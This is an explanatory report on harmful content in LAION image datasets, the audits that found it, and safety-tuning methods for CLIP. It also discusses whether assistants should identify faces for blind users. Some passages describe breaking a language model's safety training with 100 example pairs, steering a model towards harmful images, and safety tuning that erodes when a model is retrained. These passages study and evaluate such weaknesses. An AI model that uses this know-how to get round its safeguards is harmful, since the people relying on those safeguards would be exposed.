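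OpenAI kept CLIP's training pairs private. Most people who reproduce or extend CLIP therefore use open collections, most commonly LAION's, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, built the first of these as follows:

1. They took copies of web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives much of the public web.
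2. They looked for pictures with alt text and paired each picture's link with that text.
3. They downloaded the pictures and dropped duplicates, very small files and pairs with fewer than five characters of text.
4. CLIP embedded each picture and its text. They kept the pair if the cosine similarity was at least 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.
5. They published the links, the texts and the scores, but not the pictures, which users download for themselves.

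*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) did the same on a larger scale, with thresholds of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. This removed about 90% of 50 billion pictures and left 5.85 billion.

LAION-400M came with CLIP embeddings of its images and a search index, so LAION had already done the slow part of building an image search engine.

### A filter for relevance

The similarity threshold tests only whether a text fits its picture. A picture of abuse passes if its text describes it accurately, while a harmless holiday photo with the text "IMG_2041" probably fails.

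LAION dealt with harm separately, using CLIP embeddings to look for illegal pictures and remove them. In LAION-5B it left in offensive but legal pictures and tagged about 3% of the collection as NSFW so that users could decide what to include. The makers of DataComp, a later collection, were stricter. Before applying the CLIP filter, they discarded pictures and texts that their classifiers flagged, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains.

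In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who investigated LAION-5B. Thiel said LAION had compared pictures with a list of unwanted keywords, some of them badly chosen. One was a legal concept, which a model trained on captions can barely recognise. He said LAION could have removed every known abusive picture during the crawl with help from a child-safety organisation.

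### What the 2021 audit found

In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe entered everyday words into the public search page, including names for female relatives, nationalities and ethnic groups (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021). Many results clearly came from pornographic websites, and some showed sexual violence. Searches about jobs, beauty and politics tended to return stereotypes.

LAION had reported that its detector flagged less than 1% of the pictures as NSFW. This is consistent with the search results, because 1% of the collection would be about four million pictures, enough to fill the first page of many searches.

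The search program could also have been at fault, so Birhane and colleagues checked the data directly. They downloaded the texts and links for all 414 million pairs and selected those whose text contained any of three words they had searched for. For the three words, 34%, 28% and 16% of the pairs also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the text or link. LAION's own tags marked only about 5% of these 25,201 pairs as NSFW and 59% as unlikely to be NSFW.

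These percentages are probably too high. The list included "hot", which appears in "photo" and "hotel", so a simple text match would flag many harmless links. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that the method was crude. The pictures they saw are better evidence of harmful content than the percentages.

Their examples also show that CLIP can misjudge relevance. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, an accurate description scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife scored 0.31. With a threshold of 0.3, LAION would have dropped the accurate description and kept the false one. With the lower threshold used for LAION-5B, it would have kept both.

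Birhane and colleagues also found offensive words attached to harmless pictures. They concluded that a filter has to examine the picture and the text together, and that CLIP was unsuited to filtering because it passes on its own biases. OpenAI had advised in its documentation against using CLIP even for image search without thorough testing.

The three researchers also worried that collecting images takes less effort than cleaning up afterwards. LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would buy at least another billion image-text pairs. Checking them takes specialised software and people willing to look at the results, and the researchers and their helpers reported nausea and headaches from doing so.

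### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

A tip led Thiel to examine LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in September 2023. His first sample produced no matches. The matching service he used accepted about five images a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion images would have taken about 37 years.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, mainly hash matching. Hash matching computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from a file and compares it with the hashes of known abusive pictures. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after small changes like resizing. Neither can find a picture that is not yet on a list of known abusive pictures.

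Classifiers can find new pictures because they estimate how likely a picture is to be abusive from its content. They also make mistakes, so Thiel sent the pictures they rated most likely to be abusive to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that can legally check such material.

He also searched the dataset for pictures whose embeddings were similar to those of confirmed abusive pictures, using a picture as the query instead of text. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check against known hashes. The embeddings that let anyone search a collection also helped him find abusive pictures and report them.

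The researchers didn't view the pictures themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They sent links to the matching service and reported matches to C3P and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Stanford researchers found 3,226 suspected cases of CSAM in LAION's dataset, or about one per 1.8 million entries, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, as reported in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In their report, the researchers called this a "significant undercount" because lists of known pictures are incomplete, about 30% of the links they checked no longer worked, they had no access to the pictures LAION originally downloaded, and the classifiers that narrowed the search were not very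 accurate. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

### Was it an undercount?

LAION (2024) compared LAION-5B with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with 3,114 hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. LAION called this an upper limit, partly because many of the links were probably dead, and said the result refuted claims that the dataset contained many thousands.

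LAION's breakdown of the matches weakens this argument. The two charities' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's hashes. Without his investigation, LAION's "upper limit" would have been much lower. LAION also used exact hashes, which miss any copy that someone has resized or saved again.

So 2,236 is an upper limit only for working links that matched those lists. The dataset may have pointed to more abusive pictures, since some may not be on any list. Thiel's multiple is also a guess, and the true number remains unknown.

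### Withdrawal and return

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2023) said that the datasets held only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. People who find a security flaw normally tell the organisation responsible, so that it can act before the flaw becomes public.

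On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Users must state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading it. LAION removed the 2,236 links, another 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information, and about 65 million pairs that had both a high NSFW score and suspicious text. A second, stricter version leaves out most NSFW pictures, about 176 million pairs in all.

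If LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the old version with the new one and obtained a list of them. Thiel had feared this, and at one point thought the datasets should be scrapped. For Re-LAION-5B, LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so someone who still holds the original can use the new version to clean it without learning which links were illegal.

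### What cleaning can't undo

LAION asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it, but it can't force them to. Dead links don't solve the problem either, because a picture that has disappeared from the web may still be on the disk of someone who downloaded it in 2022.

Deleting a link also doesn't change a model that has already learned from the picture. Thiel thought most of the harm came from image generators trained on LAION-5B, particularly an early version of Stable Diffusion. When Re-LAION-5B appeared, he praised the clean-up but called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from a major model-sharing site only that week. Developers can also try to retrain a model to avoid such content, but neither step changes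 the copies users have already downloaded.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later audits have found similar problems in other collections. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion pairs and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. CommonPool's makers had filtered out NSFW content and added a tool that blurs faces. Hong and colleagues still found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the collection included at least 136,000 pictures of résumés. The blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can also turn it off, and anyone can use its file of face locations to find the faces.

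Even data for protective tools can contain abusive images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity detectors. It found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors, including more than 120 of identified victims. C3P looked only for pictures it already knew, so this is probably an undercount as well. The collection had been available for download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited or used it or a detector trained on it, according to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The site that hosted the collection removed the pictures after C3P sent a notice.

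*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used models to label people in nearly the whole collection by apparent gender and ethnicity. Among pictures whose text contained a crime-related word, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the collection overall. The share labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled white was 22% lower. These differences could affect what a search for a "suspicious person" returns. The researchers showed that models trained on such data pick up much of its gender bias, but their results on race were inconclusive.

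Dataset makers have started to apply these lessons. *MONET* (2026) describes an image collection built partly from LAION's data. Its makers first removed 1.29 million pictures that were missing from the stricter Re-LAION version, then 1.19 million more that at least one of three NSFW detectors flagged. Finally, they inspected the 100 nearest neighbours, by embedding, of a few known NSFW pictures and found nothing harmful. This check is useful, but it can't show how many harmful pictures remain among the collection's 118.6 million.

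### Would secrecy have been safer?

When LAION released LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues argued that openness makes datasets safer because anyone can inspect them, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't examine the data behind most large models. Thiel's later analysis supports their argument. He told Hendrix that he could do it only because the data was open, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI's training pairs for CLIP have never had a comparable public audit.

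Birhane and colleagues welcomed being able to inspect such a dataset, but thought LAION's idea of "democratization" was too narrow because it left out the people in the pictures. They suggested releasing such data only for non-commercial research, at least until others had studied it. Once a dataset is public, many people may copy it before anyone finds a problem.

LAION also presented its search tool as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and request their removal. Hong and colleagues reply that this leaves the work to people who may not know they are in the dataset, and that others could use the tool to gather information about them. When one person found pictures from their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION member referred them to the website that hosted the pictures. The public search page has since gone offline, but its code remains available.

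The evidence supports letting outsiders audit training data, but an audit doesn't require a public download or search page. LAION could have given child-protection groups and researchers access first, and it now checks who downloads Re-LAION-5B. A developer can also audit its own data privately, but this protects the public only if the developer acts on what it finds. Google's researchers found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, and Google never released the image generator it had trained partly on that data.

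LAION also drew criticism for its open datasets that companies with secret datasets avoided. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders now struggle to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION's datasets.

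## Can a model be tuned to avoid harmful images, or to seek them?

Training a new matching model on cleaned data is expensive, so researchers have tried to change finished models with a short extra round of training. This can remove most harmful pictures from the top of the search results. It also makes the model worse at some other tasks, and the same training examples can be used to make a model find harmful pictures instead of avoiding them.

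### Safe-CLIP's sets of four

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, were probably the first to do this for a matching model. They wanted CLIP to treat a harmful picture or sentence as though someone had cleaned it first, so that a search for a violent scene in a street would bring up an ordinary street. For this they needed harmful examples paired with harmless equivalents. No such collection existed, so they built one called ViSU, with 165,000 sets of four:

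1. a photograph from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes
2. the photograph's caption, written by a person
3. a harmful version of the caption, written by a language model and based on one of 20 categories, such as hate, nudity, drug use or weapons
4. a picture that an image generator made from the harmful caption.

Training starts with two copies of CLIP. One stays frozen as a reference, while the other changes. Two redirection losses move the harmful items, and the simpler of them is

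$$L_{\text{redir}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\cos\big(T(t_i^{*}),\,T_0(t_i)\big)+\cos\big(V(v_i^{*}),\,V_0(v_i)\big)\Big)$$

N is the number of sets in the batch. In set i, $v_i$ is the harmless picture, $t_i$ is its caption, and $v_i^{*}$ and $t_i^{*}$ are the harmful versions. V and T are the image and text encoders being trained, $V_0$ and $T_0$ are their frozen copies, and cos is cosine similarity. If a batch holds one set, and its two captions start with a similarity of 0.6 and its two pictures with 0.5, the loss starts at −1.1. It reaches its minimum of −2 when the embedding of each harmful item points in the same direction as the original CLIP's embedding of its harmless partner.

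The other redirection loss works between pictures and text. It is CLIP's contrastive loss with the captions swapped, so the harmless photograph is matched with the harmful caption and the harmful picture with the harmless caption.

Redirection alone would damage the model's handling of ordinary pictures. Two preservation losses therefore keep the embeddings of harmless pictures and captions close to their original CLIP values, and keep each picture matched with its own caption.

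### What the searches returned

To test Safe-CLIP on real pictures, Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful pictures with 10,000 random ones from LAION-400M, then searched the mixture with harmful captions from ViSU. They ran this test once for each of three sources of harmful pictures. Two contained nudity and pornography. The third, SMID, is a research collection on moral judgement, from which they took pictures showing, for example, harm and discrimination.

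The original CLIP ranked a harmful picture first in 57.1%, 55.2% and 47.8% of searches, compared with 8.4%, 9.8% and 16.7% for Safe-CLIP. Filtering the training data was much less effective, as a model trained on DataComp still ranked a harmful picture first in 50 to 64% of searches. All of these rates may be slightly too low because the researchers counted every LAION picture as harmless, although that dataset contains some pornography.

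Safe-CLIP did less well when the query was a harmful picture and the results were captions. On SMID, the share of harmful top results fell only from 41.4% to 34.5%.

To succeed in these tests, a model must give a deliberately inaccurate result. For one explicit picture, Safe-CLIP's top caption described a girl enjoying music with headphones. That may suit a school's picture search, but not someone who needs to know what a picture shows. When the researchers put Safe-CLIP's image encoder into the chat model LLaVA, the share of NSFW descriptions for one set of nude pictures fell from 62.6% to 26.7%. The pictures were the same, so many of the new descriptions presumably left out or misreported the main content. A blind person checking whether a stranger has sent an explicit photo would be worse off with this model.

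### The cost in accuracy

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, measured how the tuning affects zero-shot classification. Average accuracy over 11 tests was 74.3% for CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They call this a 22% drop, meaning 22 percentage points, which is about 30% of the original accuracy. On a test with 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%.

When Yousaf and colleagues tuned CLIP on only ViSU's harmless photographs and captions, average accuracy still fell to 67.3%. About a third of the loss therefore came from tuning a broad model on a narrow set of everyday scenes, rather than from redirection.

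The loss in performance also depends on the choice of tests. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP and Safe-CLIP on five datasets. On the three where CLIP did well, which all use ordinary categories such as "dog" or "aeroplane", Safe-CLIP lost only 2 to 7 points. Yousaf and colleagues included harder tasks, such as telling car models apart or recognising objects in sketches. They also retrained Safe-CLIP with their own settings, which may explain part of the difference. A botanist would probably notice the loss, though a family searching for beach photos might hardly notice it.

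### Redirecting to the nearest safe neighbour

Yousaf and colleagues blame two features of Safe-CLIP for the loss. First, each harmful item has a fixed harmless partner, which is often a poor match. ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake next to some fruit, and a man stealing from a cash register with a snowboarder. Second, the contrastive loss pushes a harmful item away from every other harmless caption in the batch, even one that would fit better, such as a caption about a child sitting at a table with food.

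Their own method, SafeR-CLIP, makes three changes:

1. Before training, the original CLIP compares each harmful caption with all the harmless captions in the dataset. The most similar one, together with its photograph, becomes the new target.
2. The harmful partner becomes the only negative example, so the loss no longer pushes harmful items away from other harmless captions.
3. Training starts with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds more distant pairs later.

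For pictures, the new loss between pictures and text is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{\,a_i-b_i}\big)$$

$$a_i=\cos\big(V(v_i^{*}),T_0(t_i^{*})\big),\qquad b_i=\cos\big(V(v_i^{*}),T_0(\hat t_i)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is how well the harmful picture fits its harmful caption, and $b_i$ is how well it fits $\hat t_i$, the nearest harmless caption. If $a_i$ is 0.3 and $b_i$ is 0.1, the picture contributes 0.80 to the sum. If training reverses the two scores, the contribution falls to 0.60. A second loss does the same for harmful captions.

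Average zero-shot accuracy rose to 60.2%, 8 points above Safe-CLIP but still 14 points below the original CLIP. The second change alone produced about half of the improvement. Average accuracy also fell on a version of SigLIP, from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's.

Because so many of ViSU's pairs match badly, Yousaf and colleagues also built a new test, NSFWCaps, with 1,000 sets of four. They started from NoCaps, a collection of captioned photographs with many objects that are rare or missing in COCO. A language model changed only the detail in each caption that matters for safety, for example by adding a handgun beside a vase of flowers on a table. An image generator then produced about 4,500 pictures. They kept those that automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe and whose captions stayed closest to the originals.

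The table gives the share of searches in which the intended harmless item came first.

| Query → intended result | Test | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful caption → harmless picture | ViSU | 2.8% | 14.5% | 27.9% |
| Harmful caption → harmless picture | NSFWCaps | 3.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| Harmful picture → harmless caption | ViSU | 5.5% | 23.8% | 24.6% |
| Harmful picture → harmless caption | NSFWCaps | 7.9% | 47.1% | 72.3% |
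| Harmless caption → its own picture | ViSU | 36.8% | 49.1% | 52.0% |
| Harmless caption → its own picture | NSFWCaps | 69.6% | 76.6% | 81.8% |

In the first four rows, the collection contained both versions of each item. CLIP scored low there, as an ordinary search engine should, because the harmful picture fits the harmful caption better. SafeR-CLIP's large lead on NSFWCaps may be partly due to the test's design, because SafeR-CLIP is trained to redirect each harmful caption to a very similar harmless one, and the test selects pairs with very similar captions.

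The last two rows show that searches for harmless pictures improved, even though zero-shot accuracy fell. ViSU's training photographs are everyday scenes with full captions, much like the test pictures, so tuning improved searches for such pictures while lowering the model's accuracy on flowers and sketches.

### A separate region for harmful content

Safe-CLIP's method is meant to make a model ignore harmful content. HySAC, introduced by Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, instead keeps the distinction between harmful and harmless content and makes it easy to read. It places embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which room grows much faster with distance from the centre than in flat space. This suits hierarchies, because a few general ideas can sit near the centre and their many special cases further out.

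HySAC treats a harmful scene as a special case of a harmless one, and a picture as a special case of its caption. If d is the distance from the centre, training aims for

$$d(t) < d(v) < d(t^{*}) < d(v^{*})$$

so harmless captions lie closest to the centre, followed by harmless pictures, harmful captions and harmful pictures. Contrastive losses keep related items together. A further set of losses imagines a cone that opens outwards from each general item and penalises any special case that falls outside it.

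A program can then shift a harmful query inwards to where harmless items usually lie, while roughly keeping its subject. In the ViSU test, Poppi and colleagues found that HySAC ranked the harmless partner first in 30.5% of searches with harmful captions, compared with 2.0% for CLIP, 8.0% for the original Safe-CLIP and 14.5% for the retrained Safe-CLIP. HySAC matched or beat CLIP on three of the five classification datasets and scored one or two points lower on the other two.

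When the researchers instead steered HySAC towards harmful content, it ranked the harmful partner first in 81.1% of searches, compared with 68.4% for CLIP. HySAC was therefore better than CLIP at both avoiding and finding the harmful pictures, depending on a setting outside the model.

Safe-CLIP still ranked the exact harmful partner first in 47.7% of these searches. The model had clearly retained much of what it had learned about NSFW concepts, although the paper's subtitle describes "removing" them.

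HySAC can also sort pictures, since distance from the centre indicates how harmful a picture is. On 442 mixed pictures, it had a false alarm rate of 16.5% and a miss rate of 6.8%. A slightly lower threshold cut the misses to 0.2% but raised the false alarms to 43.7%. The main results include a detection rate of 99.5% on 1,000 nude pictures, which matches the figure for the lower threshold. At the higher threshold, HySAC detected 89.2%. A set of only nude pictures can't produce false alarms, so the 99.5% overstates how well HySAC sorts pictures.

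### Who would steer towards harmful content?

A moderator at a photo-sharing site has to find harmful pictures to remove them. A model that returns peaceful street scenes when the moderator searches for violence would make this harder. People who audit training data, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, also need to find harmful pictures. Some adults, such as historians who need photographs of a massacre, have good reasons to look for disturbing but legal pictures.

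Someone who wants harmful pictures for their own sake would benefit from the same ability. Any training signal that marks what is harmful has this problem, because a program can use the same score to exclude pictures or to collect them.

Under the heading "Dual-use implications", the HySAC researchers argued that people can misuse any such model, including the standard CLIP, and that keeping the model aware of harmful content makes its biases easier to find than erasing that knowledge would. They also promised to release HySAC with a program that can't steer towards unsafe content, and noted that whoever deploys the model can block unsafe results altogether.

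Their first argument has some merit. CLIP has been public since 2021 and already found the harmful partner in two thirds of searches, so HySAC gives only modest extra help to someone determined to find harmful content. The restricted program is weaker protection, because the separation between harmful and harmless content is in the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run them with other software. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can protect it better by limiting the second direction to trained moderators and recording their searches.

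Safe-CLIP changes the model's weights, which the Safe-CLIP team argue is safer than adding a separate filter because nobody can switch the change off by editing the program. They also merge the changes into the model so that recipients don't get the original weights too. But anyone can still download the original CLIP. Safety tuning can protect the users of a service whose operator wants it, such as a picture search for schools, but it has little effect on someone who runs their own model and doesn't want it.

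The researchers were more cautious with their data than with their models. The Safe-CLIP team released the tuned model openly but gives ViSU's captions only to verified researchers who promise to use them for research. They withheld the harmful pictures and said they would never release the language model that wrote the harmful captions, whose safety training had been broken with just 100 example pairs. But the team also released the details needed to regenerate the pictures, so that others could reproduce the work, and this makes withholding the pictures less effective. Yousaf and colleagues likewise planned to release the harmful captions for research and keep the pictures private.

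Research into how safety tuning fails also carries a dual-use risk. The ethics statement of *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a study mainly of language models, notes that findings about when safety degrades can help people both build defences and identify vulnerable models.

### Whose idea of harm?

All of these methods depend on someone deciding which examples are harmful. Safe-CLIP treated every generated caption and picture as harmful, but 20 people who reviewed 1,000 of the sets judged only 73.2% of the generated pictures to be unsafe.

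For *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 195,000 sets and labelled each generated caption and picture separately. In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one of the two was harmless. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office. Safe-CLIP's method would then change how the model represents offices. ShieldCLIP redirects only the items labelled harmful. When the researchers used it as the text encoder of an image generator, 3.5% of the pictures made from a standard set of risky prompts were harmful, compared with 21.8% for Safe-CLIP and 38.1% without tuning.

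The labels are still imperfect. They come from automatic classifiers, and in a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the picture labels. One of the picture classifiers, Q16, also helped to select the pictures in NSFWCaps. Because of evidence that Q16 isn't very reliable, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) replaced it in *SPQR*, a test of safety-tuned image generators.

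ShieldCLIP accepts that no complete definition of safety is possible and works from a list of 578 concepts in 28 categories. The "discrimination" category contains "homophobia" but also "LGBTQ+ individuals". Another category is "mental health issues". Each caption gets its own label, so mentioning one of these concepts doesn't automatically make it harmful. Even so, a model tuned on such data might steer searches away from wedding photos of gay couples or a poster for a support group. Searching for such pictures before and after tuning would show whether it does.

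The Safe-CLIP paper also acknowledges that what the model treats as harmful may reflect the social groups represented in the language model's training data. A hospital, a newspaper and a primary school would set different limits anyway, but a redirection built into the weights applies the same limits to all of them.

### One model, three different results

Three of the papers tested the original CLIP on nude pictures from the same source, mixed with 10,000 pictures from LAION-400M, using harmful captions from ViSU. These are the shares of harmful results they found:

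| Tests reported for | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP (2023) | 57.1% | 8.4% | – |
| HySAC (2025) | 21.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP (2025) | 99.6% | 43.1% | 27.0% |

The captions probably explain part of the difference. The Safe-CLIP team searched with captions about sex and nudity, while the HySAC researchers used captions from all of ViSU's harmful categories. A caption about theft is unlikely to bring up a nude picture. Yousaf and colleagues had also retrained Safe-CLIP. Tuning reduced harmful results in all three tests, but none of the percentages predicts what a user of a particular picture search would see.

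Another limitation is that researchers can't ethically collect real harmful pictures on a large scale, so the models learn from generated ones, which may differ from what people post. Tests on real pictures show that some of the learning carries over. None of the methods was tested on CSAM, which researchers generally can't legally hold, so the results for nudity and violence don't show whether a tuned model would avoid retrieving it.

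The Safe-CLIP paper advises against removing all unsafe content from training data, because its method works only if a model has first learned what to avoid. This doesn't justify keeping illegal images, which have to be removed from the collection whatever model searches it.

The tuning also may not last. Developers often retrain a model on their own pictures, such as a shop's products. Alam and colleagues retrained safety-tuned image generators on harmless pictures, and many of them began producing harmful images again. Picture quality stayed high, so an owner might not notice the change. For most of the safety-tuning methods that held up better, training a small set of added weights weakened the safety tuning less than retraining the whole model did. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that generators tuned to forget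 harmful concepts still held hidden embeddings related to them.

Image generators work differently from matching models, but many use CLIP's text encoder. Safe-CLIP's results show that a tuned matching model can also retain harmful associations. The published figures for Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC describe the models straight after safety tuning, so an archive that adapts one of them to its own photographs would have to repeat the safety tests.

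## Should an assistant tell a blind user who is in front of them?

In 2023, blind people testing Be My AI, the assistant in the Be My Eyes app, found that it had stopped describing the people in their photos. OpenAI had begun masking faces before its GPT-4 model processed a picture. Testers still got descriptions of their surroundings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which draws on a New York Times report.

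GPT-4 could recognise well-known people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When it didn't recognise someone, it could get their gender or mood wrong. It might also correctly identify a man as a chief executive but give him the wrong name.

In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes called the missing descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" for its users. Without them, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos and social media. The company said it was asking only for description ("an older woman with grey hair, smiling"), not identification ("your neighbour Ruth"), which raised much harder legal questions. It also warned that the app might reject some photos of people while the company worked on a solution with OpenAI.

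A week later, OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces and other features without naming anyone. It also hoped "someday" to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do", if it could address concerns about privacy and bias.

### The argument from equality

A sighted person who walks into a meeting sees at once which colleagues are there, while a blind person has to ask or wait for each of them to speak. If software can tell blind people who is in the room, withholding it denies them information that everyone else there already has.

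This is a good argument for naming people the user already knows, but not for naming strangers, because sighted people can't tell a stranger's name by looking at him. A tool that searched the web for a stranger's face would give blind users an ability that nobody has by eyesight alone.

A description can also help a user identify someone. A user who hears that a tall man with a red beard is sitting by the window may know who he is. But this fails with people who look ordinary, and it is slow in a room of twelve people.

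### The argument from consent

Someone wearing camera glasses may pass hundreds or thousands of people in a day. Three Democratic senators argued in a March 2026 letter to Meta that these people have no practical way to agree to face recognition, or even to know about it (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*). The senators accepted that the technology might benefit blind people.

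People recognise their neighbours without asking permission, so lack of consent alone can't settle whether an assistant should name the person in front of a blind user. But people remember only faces they have come across, whereas a program can store the faces of people the user has never met, record when and where it detected each of them, and send that record to a company. The consent objection is therefore strong against naming strangers or storing their faces, but weak against recognising a friend who has agreed to it.

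The two arguments conflict most directly over people the user knows who haven't agreed to be identified. A sighted woman can see that her violent former husband has come into the room. A blind woman has at least as good a reason to want to know, but he would never consent to her phone identifying him. Yet a violent man could use the same function to spot the woman who left him.

That second case raises the other main objection, that nobody can restrict the feature to blind people. EPIC's *WIRED* (2026) reports that in April 2026 more than 70 advocacy groups demanded that Meta scrap its plans for face recognition in glasses, warning that stalkers and abusers could silently identify strangers in public.

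### What blind people and bystanders ask for

The Be My AI test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000 by September 2023, and its members requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know what other people looked like, in person and in social media posts, and what they themselves looked like in photos. One was moved by descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI reported "many impassioned comments" about this but didn't say how many there were. The comments it described were mainly about appearance rather than names.

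Bystanders have expressed their views mostly through campaigns. Liz Hunter, who founded Stop Smart Glasses, argues that when someone chooses to wear a camera on their face, everyone else has to live with that choice. Guy Holder, a teacher, started a petition to the British Parliament in June 2026 for a ban on selling the glasses.

The testers and campaigners all volunteered, so neither group can represent blind people or the public in general. They also answered different questions, as the campaigners object mainly to covert filming. Someone who objects to a stranger filming them might be happy for a blind colleague's phone to recognise them. A useful survey would ask the same people how they feel about being recognised by a friend, a colleague and a stranger, and whether their answers would change if that person were blind.

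### Meta's NameTag

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing face recognition for its smart glasses, under the internal name NameTag. According to Android Authority, Meta considered introducing it at a conference for blind people before a wider release, but didn't do so. An internal document described launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when Meta expected its critics to be busy with other things.

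Reporters then found much of the system on people's phones. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published on 4 June, examined Meta AI, an app that people had downloaded more than 50 million times and that owners need for important functions of the glasses. Core parts of NameTag had been in it since January, although Meta hadn't switched the feature on. Two outside researchers checked the findings. The code would have worked as follows:

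1. One model finds a face in the picture from the glasses, and another crops it.
2. A third model turns the crop into a faceprint, an embedding of that face.
3. The app compares the faceprint with others stored on the phone. If it finds a match, it alerts the wearer.
4. If it finds none, it saves the cropped face in a folder marked "pending".

It was unclear whose faces Meta would put in the stored set. A version from May invited wearers to "remember the people you met", which suggests acquaintances. But the app could receive new faceprints from Meta, so wearers might not have been the only ones adding people. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) lists existing connections on Facebook or Instagram as one option Meta had considered.

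Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, responded that "the feature does not exist". Stone had some basis for this, since no part of the system was running or sending face data to Meta, according to a researcher cited in Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*. But the app did contain the software for it. The day after the report, Meta released a version without that software, in which WIRED found only fragments, such as a dormant link to a recognised person's profile. Stone then described the feature as purely exploratory (Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026)).

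People disagree about why the code disappeared. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credit the public outcry. Quintin, who works for EFF, was one of the researchers who had checked WIRED's analysis. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta wouldn't tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind people. In July its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses of face recognition, including as a tool for people with visual impairments (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Blind people are one of several possible user groups, and the conference proposal would have made them the first audience for a product meant for everyone. This supports the second objection. Even if engineers could limit recognition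 to blind users, a company that sells glasses to the general public has a commercial reason not to.

In their March letter, the senators asked Meta to explain by 6 April how it would obtain consent, handle face data, test for bias and prevent misuse (Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*). On 29 October two of the three, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, opened a broader inquiry into the glasses. They asked whether Meta had tested the product's safety and studied its effect on human rights before releasing it, and what safeguards it has now (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta’s ‘Pervert Glasses’*). They also asked about allegations that Meta trains its AI on sensitive images of people without their consent (Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). Meta had until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators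 send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

### The backlash and disabled wearers

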